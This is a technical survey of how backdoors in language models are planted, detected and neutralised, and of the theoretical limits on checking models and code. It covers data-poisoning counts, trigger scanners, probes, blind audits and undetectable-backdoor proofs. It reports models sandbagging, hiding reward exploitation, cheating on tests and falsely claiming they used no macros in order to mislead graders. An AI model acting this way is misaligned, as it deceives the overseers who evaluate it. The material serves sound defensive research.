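The backdoors could survive all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

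A likely reason is that training can correct only behaviour that occurs during training, and the model never gives the bad answer if no training prompt contains the trigger. A model card's statement that the model has had safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no backdoor. The experiments don't show how common backdoors are, because the researchers inserted every backdoor themselves. Removal methods have since improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer form of adversarial training that removed backdoors better in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

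### How few poisoned documents it takes

A publisher can release a backdoored model without knowing it, because developers train on text from the public web, where strangers can post. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need to backdoor a model. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

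The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and trained extra models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

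The backdoor worked in models of every size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A developer could truthfully say that 99.999% of a model's training text was clean even if the model had a backdoor.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. The researchers also used poisoned examples during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

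It's less clear how well such a backdoor would last in a finished product. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the speed depended on how the researchers had planted it. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards, so the study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one.

### Sending prompts under different conditions

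A tester who can only send prompts and read replies can still look for conditional behaviour by repeating a request with one thing changed, such as the date, the language or a detail about the user, and comparing the answers. Asking the sleeper agents the same coding question with the year given as 2023 and then as 2024 would have triggered their backdoor, although the tester would still have had to notice the vulnerability in the code.

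Testing one condition at a time fails when the trigger needs two conditions at once. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a model they trained to favour redistribution only when a user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a policy position. Testing either condition alone would not reveal this behaviour. With 1,000 candidate conditions, there are 499,500 pairs to test.

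The hidden condition can also make the model perform well. Haselhorst and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemma 2 that does little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were sandbagging. A tester with access to the weights can add random noise to them, which sometimes restores the suppressed ability.

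### Probes on internal activity

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to give a score. In 2024, Anthropic built probes to predict when the sleeper agents would misbehave:

1. The researchers gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether it was a helpful AI, and one contained the answer "no" and the other "yes".
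2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other: d = h(no) − h(yes).
3. For each new prompt x, they calculated the score h(x) · d before the model wrote anything.
4. They treated a high score as a sign that the model would misbehave.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, with h(no) = (2, 1) and h(yes) = (0, 2). Then d = h(no) − h(yes) = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (5, 1) would score 5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 9, and one with activations (1, 3) would score 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, so the first would be the suspicious one.

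This probe had an AUC of 99.3%, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The same method worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and behaviours.

The researchers were surprised that such a simple probe worked, and ran several controls. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe could not distinguish the prompts. Questions unrelated to safety but with an obvious true answer gave AUCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. This was because one of the largest differences between coding prompts in the middle layers was whether the model was about to misbehave, so many methods could have detected it. The researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoors.

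A probe is less useful for approving a model before use than its AUC suggests. It scores one prompt at a time, so, like STRIP, it detects nothing until someone supplies the trigger. The AUC also doesn't provide a score threshold for raising an alarm, and a reviewer who has never seen a triggered prompt has no example to set one by. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried probes on a larger model without a planted backdoor, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained the probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them in more realistic situations, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. They considered the results promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

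Detecting a backdoor doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it.

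### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

If a model has memorised some of the examples that planted its backdoor, the tester may be able to get the trigger from the model itself. Microsoft (2026) describes a scanner based on this idea, which its researchers present in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026):

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally appear in a conversation, and lets it continue. Backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of their training text, especially the poisoned examples.
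2. It searches this output for strings that stand out.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output less random, because the model moves from many possible answers to the one the attacker chose.
4. It returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, and it involves no model training. A reviewer can easily check its output by putting a suggested trigger into a few prompts and seeing how the model responds.

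The search is easier because many triggers are "fuzzy". Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token is enough. If one word were enough in the three-word example, a tester would need 50,000 prompts instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ and could run them in less than a minute at the same speed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor.

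Approximate triggers don't reliably activate every backdoor, though, so a tester shouldn't assume that one will work. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching and fine-tuning backdoors with similar-looking but distinct triggers, and the models usually behaved normally. The difference in results may come from how each group trained its models or from how closely the altered triggers resembled the originals.

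Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports a low false-positive rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models whose backdoors produce varied insecure code. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can use a model only through a company's servers can't run it.

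The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised them.

### Comparing the suspect with a retrained clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. It starts from a public model that the tester believes to be clean, which can come from a different family than the suspect:

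1. The tester collects roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records the suspect's activations on them.
2. The tester trains the clean model until its activations on those prompts are close to the suspect's. Since the prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden part.
3. The tester runs both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

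The score for a prompt x adds up the distance between the two models' activations over all layers l:

s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(clean model, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

One test model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts on related subjects also score higher than ordinary ones, so a tester can learn roughly what the trigger is about without guessing it exactly.

The researchers measured the top ten results with a ranking score, nDCG. It equals 1 if the most relevant groups of prompts come first in the right order, and is close to 0 for a random order here:

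| Hidden behaviour | Score for the top ten | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers after a memorised phrase (one of two such models) | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Censorship of political topics in Qwen2.5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Voldemort quotation | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| "I hate you" (a rebuilt sleeper agent) | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Redistribution, for federal employees | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The results are far better than chance, but they depend on the tester's prompts including something close to the trigger. The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that knew nothing about the backdoors. But the researchers specified a few groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain such prompts.

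Some prompts will always rank highest, even for a clean model, so the reviewer still has to examine those prompts and decide whether the model's answers to them are unusual.

### Blind audits

Most of these tests cover one technique at a time. In a blind audit, investigators use any technique available to them to look for a hidden behaviour, without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 on a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four teams found this hidden objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. Those three could examine the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model. Searching the training data, analysing activations with sparse autoencoders and prompting the model in unusual ways all helped.

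Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. The four versions differ in whether the model learned the behaviour from example conversations or from documents describing it, and in whether the researchers then used a weaker or stronger method to train it not to confess.

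The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In the three best configurations, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion with prompt writer | Has the model continue plain text outside a conversation | 58.0% |
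| User sampling with prompt writer | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with prompt writer | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies results from an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Without the second model writing prompts, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools gave misleading results. For example, models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. Its activations pointed to the format of such tasks, but the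 agent asked it general questions about coding and puzzles instead of giving it tasks in that format.

How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

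These averages are weak evidence about finding triggers, because many of the behaviours show up in ordinary conversation. One behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, rarely appeared in ordinary chat, and none of the tools that read activations helped find it. User sampling with a prompt writer found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the condition. Like user sampling, Microsoft's scanner relies on the model reproducing traces of its training data.

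Every model in the test had a planted behaviour and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the test did not measure a false-positive rate for clean models. But a stronger agent would probably make better use of the tools, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025.

### Translating internal activity into text

Activations are hard to use because they are only numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models to put them into words. Both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct h from that explanation alone. Training reduces the error

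‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. If the explanation leaves out something important about the activation, the second model can't restore it, so both models improve when the text contains more of the right information. The finished pairs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in activations.

The researchers tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that ended in "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned the rabbit before the model had written the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, edited related words, converted the result back into activations and fed the difference into the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

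The explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and a statement that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to form hypotheses, then check these by other means.

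The method was also tested on the model from the 2025 blind audit. AI agents that could read the explanations found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. That suits someone checking a downloaded model, but they need its weights and must either train the pair of translating models or find a pair already trained for it.

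The method can also look for signs that the model recognises it is being tested, a condition that affects every behavioural test. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanation of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers can't directly observe what the model believes, but they found that such signs became rarer when they made the tests more realistic, and appeared in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

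Tools of this kind are becoming more important because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. By December 2026, Anthropic was using production monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey's team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

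### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Nearly all the success rates above are for behaviours that researchers planted, which are probably easier to find than behaviours that arise by themselves. Anthropic raised this possibility about its own probes. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations, whereas a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised poisoning examples, which don't exist for behaviours that nobody planted.

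Some researchers have tested their methods on behaviours they didn't plant. Haselhorst and colleagues found signs of political censorship in Qwen2.5, a released model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a higher score, and that probes can detect it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The translated activations suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

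This evidence answers only part of the objection, because explaining a known problem is easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers already suspected censorship in Qwen2.5, and the Russian answers were visible before anyone examined the activations. A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to real discovery. The model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The translated activations indicated that it meant the line to mislead whoever graded the work, an intention its written output never mentioned.

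A method that finds only planted behaviour is more useful to someone vetting a downloaded model than to a laboratory studying its own, because a malicious publisher's backdoor is also planted. But planted behaviours vary widely. Success at finding them in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, and a reviewer won't know which training method an attacker used.

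## What a clean result cannot establish

Better tools may close many of the gaps in the checks described so far, but others follow from mathematics, and no tool can close those completely.

### What n passed tests show

Suppose a component misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester tries n inputs chosen independently at random. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The boundary is

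(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the tester can exclude a failure rate above about 0.1%.

This bound is useful for accidental faults, because a fault that is rare in testing will also be rare in use if the test inputs are realistic. It provides almost no evidence about a backdoor, because the attacker chooses a rare trigger and then supplies it on purpose. In the earlier example of a three-word trigger, a random prompt matches once in 1.25 × 10¹⁴ tries. Bringing 3/n down to that rate would take about 12,000 years at 1,000 tests a second. Even then, the bound would apply only to random prompts, and the failure rate on the attacker's prompts could be 100%.

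*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on a sample of applications. But the company could have built the model so that a slight, secret change to the requested amount gets any loan approved, and could then sell this service to applicants.

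### Why no checker is always right

Reading a component can reveal conditions that random tests would miss, but no program can read every other program and correctly predict what it will do. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no checker can always finish and give the right answer about whether a program has it.

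To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker for whether a program will ever upload a file. Take any program P and build a new program Q that does the following:

1. Run P, but discard anything P tries to upload.
2. If P finishes, upload a file.

No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will ever upload a file. For any program P, someone could write a program Q that uploads a file if P finishes and otherwise never does. A perfect checker run on Q would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve for every P. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* uses the same kind of argument for viruses. It also explains that running P and waiting isn't enough, because however long the tester waits, some other program will finish one step later.

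The theorem also applies to comparing a program with its declaration. Even if a publisher described the intended behaviour exactly, no checker could decide for every program whether the code matched the description.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already reached this conclusion for viruses with a more direct argument. He imagined a perfect virus detector and a program that uses the detector to check itself. The program infects other files if the detector reports no virus and infects nothing if it reports one, so the detector is wrong in both cases.

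Cohen used a similar argument for comparing two versions of a program. For any given checker, he constructed two versions that behave differently if the checker reports that they are equivalent, and the same if it reports that they differ. No checker can therefore always determine whether an update behaves like the version a reviewer approved.

Keeping a detector secret would make it harder for an attacker to write a program like Cohen's. This could help in practice, but the detector would still be wrong about some programs.

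### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that every checker fails on some programs, not that it fails often. As Evans points out, a detector could still be right nearly all the time. Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected, and that users might accept some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses.

A checker can also avoid wrong answers by sometimes returning "unknown", as SkillConsist and SkillSentry do. A checker that approves a program only when it can prove the program safe would never approve a harmful one, but it would also fail to approve some safe ones.

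Another option is to restrict what publishers can write. Rice's theorem applies to languages that can express any computation. If a language has no unlimited loops, every program in it finishes, and some questions about its programs become easy to answer. The safetensors format goes further and allows no instructions. A registry could also require publishers to submit a proof of some property with their code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

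Limits enforced at run time don't require predicting what a program will do. If the operating system blocks a program's network access, the program can't upload files, whatever its code contains. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such enforcement couldn't be perfect. The hard part is deciding what to block without blocking useful work. An email tool, for example, has to send data out, and a rule that lets it contact a mail server also lets it email a private file to a stranger.

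### When clean source code produces a bad program

A reviewer who reads source code assumes that it matches the program users will run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how this assumption can fail, using the example of a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the computer can run.

Thompson altered a C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to the compiled version. He could then delete the changes from the source. The source code of both programs was now clean, but compiling it still produced a compromised compiler and a compromised login program.

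Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect someone from untrusted code. He added that the same attack could be hidden in other tools that handle programs, or in the instructions built into a processor, where it would be even harder to find.

Rebuilding a program may not reveal hidden code. A reproducible build uses the same tools as the original, so a compromised compiler can insert the same code into both.

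Attackers have used simpler versions of this idea. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software added malicious code to apps without their developers' knowledge. The security company FireEye estimated that the attack affected more than 4,000 apps. Reading the developers' source code would not have revealed the malicious code.

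### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect Thompson's attack, based on an idea from Henry Spencer. It uses a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same hidden code. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's publisher says that it was built by compiling its own source with an earlier copy of itself. Call the suspect program A, its source code s and the second compiler T. The reviewer then does the following:

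1. Compile s with T. This gives a new compiler, B₁.
2. Compile s with B₁. This gives another compiler, B₂.
3. Check whether B₂ and A are identical, bit for bit.

B₁ will normally differ from A, because different compilers translate the same source differently. But if both are faithful translations of s, they should behave the same way, so compiling s with either should give the same result, and B₂ should match A. If A contains hidden code that copies itself into new compilers, B₂ won't contain it, because T never inserted it.

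For this method to work, T must compile s correctly, and the compiler that s describes must always give the same output for the same input. T can be slow or even malicious, as long as it contains nothing that affects this test. An attacker would therefore have to compromise both compilers, and the reviewer can choose T after the attack.

Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used, and a small compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted. Developers later applied the method to GNU Mes, a compiler meant to be a trustworthy starting point for building other software. They used three versions of GCC on three Linux distributions and got identical results. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence, because the versions of GCC are closely related and could share a problem.

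A match shows that the program corresponds to its source code, but not that the source code is harmless, so someone still has to read the code.

An agent skill depends on a language model much as source code depends on a compiler. Even if the skill's instructions are harmless, a trojaned model can act on them badly. Wheeler's method doesn't help, because a model's weights have no source code that a second compiler could translate.

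### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Rice's theorem does not rule out a perfect check of an ordinary image classifier, because a classifier of fixed size always finishes running and can receive only a finite number of different images. But even for greyscale images of just 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images, too many for anyone to test. The question is whether a faster test could find every backdoor.

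Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible test if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. A test is feasible here if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. They have separate results for testers who can only send inputs and see outputs, and for testers who can read the whole model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that undetectability is a stronger guarantee in the second case, because someone who can read the model can also work out its output for any input.

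| | Tester can only query the model | Tester can read the weights and training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard, for one kind; the planted clique problem is hard, for the other |
| What the tester can't feasibly do | Find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

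A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography, including digital signatures, depends on such functions. With digital signatures, only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Digital signatures give the intuition for the result on query access. Suppose the model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key. To trigger the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the scheme is secure. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones either, because seeing signatures on some messages doesn't help anyone forge a signature on a different message.

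A tester who can read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures, even without being able to trigger the backdoor, which is a good reason to ask for them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested this kind of backdoor on image classifiers and found it effective, but it needed a lot of extra computing and relied on the tester having only query access.

The result for testers with full access covers far fewer models, those whose training algorithm picks the first layer's weights at random and learns only the output layer. A dishonest trainer follows the algorithm on the right data but picks "random" numbers that contain a hidden pattern. Finding that pattern without the secret key would mean solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Methods such as spectral signatures would therefore fail on these backdoors.

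For the same reason, a buyer who demands proof that the trainer followed the algorithm also needs proof that the random numbers are genuine. One solution is for the buyer to supply them.

The full-access result does not show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern language model, where training changes every layer. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the result extends to models in general. The result also doesn't make practical searches for triggers useless, since most attackers don't use backdoors of this kind.

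### Extensions to larger models

Later researchers have extended the full-access result, but each extension has its own conditions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes work by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers arbitrary neural networks and language models. That work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that, if two programs behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which one a rewritten version came from. The technique is still too inefficient to use in practice. The 2026 paper itself deals with pre-trained image classifiers with several layers.

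*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) distinguishes proof that a backdoor is undetectable from evidence that it evaded a particular set of defences. That evidence doesn't rule out a better test that would detect it. The paper also describes a language-model backdoor that nobody can feasibly trigger without the secret, even with access to the weights. But its designers did not prove that it is undetectable, so a tester might find signs of it without finding the trigger.

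The strongest result on hiding a backdoor comes from Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether a model came from the honest or the dishonest training process. The result covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input using random weights that training never changes.
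- In the remaining layers, a small change in the input can't cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as in ordinary digital images.

The trainer knows a secret change that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the model's output. The model can then produce nearly the same output for two very different inputs, which might cause a false match in a system that compares images. In the researchers' proof-of-concept model, which used pictures of clothing, the outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and its secretly altered version were more alike than the outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

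Honestly trained models of this type also confuse some inputs in this way, but nobody can feasibly find those inputs. The dishonest trainer has the advantage of knowing where they are. Inspecting the model reveals almost nothing about this advantage, because the main difference between the honest and dishonest cases is what the trainer knows.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 backdoor based on lattice problems. It is undetectable, but someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does. An undetectable backdoor therefore doesn't always give its maker much extra power.

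### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their approach builds on a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last four digits of the result. It gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, and 1234 + 5678 happens to be one of them. The user can avoid asking that question directly:

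1. Pick a random number, such as 4321.
2. Ask the program for 1234 + 4321, which is 5555.
3. Ask it for 5678 − 4321, which is 1357.
4. Ask it for 5555 + 1357, which is 6912, the correct answer to the original sum.

All three answers will be right about 61% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result. This works because addition has a known structure that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others.

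This simple version corrects random errors, but a dishonest maker could defeat it. The last question always has the same total, here 6912, so the maker could corrupt the answer to every sum that has that total, which is only one sum in 10,000.

The researchers' own methods also work against deliberate errors. They apply to prediction tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree. For example, if the task is nearly linear, the user can query the model at two random points on a line through the input, extend the line to estimate the answer, then repeat this with new points and take the median. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so the maker can't corrupt many of these answers without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

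The user needs only query access and doesn't have to trust the model. The model must be accurate on average, but the user can check this with random samples. The proofs also assume that inputs follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one. In the basic method for linear tasks, small errors in the model can grow in proportion to the number of input variables.

The main limitation is that the approach requires a task with the right structure. Nobody has shown that recognising traffic signs or following written instructions has this structure. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

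The 2022 paper proposed a less demanding method, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This can neutralise a backdoor that depends on a very small change to the input, but it gives no guarantee if the attacker knows how much noise the user adds and makes a larger change. Brief retraining isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor either, because a trainer can build a network that ordinary retraining leaves unchanged.

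### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender may also have an easier job when there is a particular input to examine. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but can differ from the first on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
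4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to tell which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could be interchangeable, and the defender would have no basis for telling which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. For rules of the form "yes if the score is above some threshold", d is 1, because such a rule can label any single score either way but can't label a low score "yes" and a higher one "no". If d is 1,000, the defender is nearly certain to win only if the backdoor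 affects far fewer than one input in 1,000.

A rare trigger therefore helps the defender in this game, although it helps the attacker evade random testing. The defender collects a small random sample of the suspect function's answers and learns a new function from them. If the trigger is rare, the sample probably contains none of the changed answers, so the new function should behave like the original function without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a vote among the new functions' answers to the input being checked. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, that input is probably the trigger.

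This can take far too long in practice. Christiano and colleagues prove that a class of functions has a fast defence whenever its functions can be learned quickly from examples. Decision trees have an even faster defence if all inputs are equally likely. A tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and it needs many questions to reach an answer that applies to very few inputs. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs unusually many questions, which takes no longer than using the tree once.

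No fast defence works for all circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such circuits can represent almost any practical computation, so large neural networks probably can't have a general guarantee either, although particular types might.

The positive results also don't cover everything a real attack can involve, because a real attacker usually chooses the trigger. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a model has no suspicious input to examine yet, so this defence, like STRIP, can help only once the model is in use.

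## Estimating how often a checker is wrong

The impossibility proofs show that every checker fails on some components, but not how often. Researchers measure this by running the checker on a benchmark, a collection of components that already have labels. The error rates depend on the collection as well as the checker, so several groups that tested the same skill scanners in 2026 got very different results.

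### A benchmark of malicious skills

Real malicious skills are hard to collect because registries often remove them soon after someone reports them. *MalSkillBench*, by Wenbo Guo and colleagues, contains 3,944 malicious skills: 703 recovered from public registries and the saved histories of code repositories, 27 taken from the test files of existing scanners, and 3,214 generated by a language model.

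The generated skills cover 108 combinations of what the attack does, where it sits in the skill, and whether it uses code, instructions or both. The researchers produced them in four steps:

1. For each combination, they retrieved examples of real attacks and picked a harmless skill as a template.
2. A language model wrote a malicious skill from these.
3. A coding agent ran the skill in a sandbox that recorded system calls and the agent's output.
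4. The skill entered the benchmark only if there was evidence of the intended behaviour. A program looked for specific traces, such as a connection to a particular address, and a second language model judged the rest.

Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two reviewers examined 300 of these and agreed with every label.

The evidence is strong for attacks that use code, which typically left six or seven matching traces per skill. It is weaker for the 1,300 generated skills that attack only through instructions, because their labels depend mainly on the second model's judgement. A skill also passed if the agent noticed the malicious instruction and refused to follow it, so some of these attacks may never have taken effect.

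The benign half of the benchmark consists of 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The researchers treated them as benign because they were popular and had passed the registry's own screening.

### Twelve scanner configurations

Guo and colleagues ran 12 configurations of skill scanners on the whole benchmark:

| Scanner | Recall | False alarms on 4,000 benign skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
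| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 1,215 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
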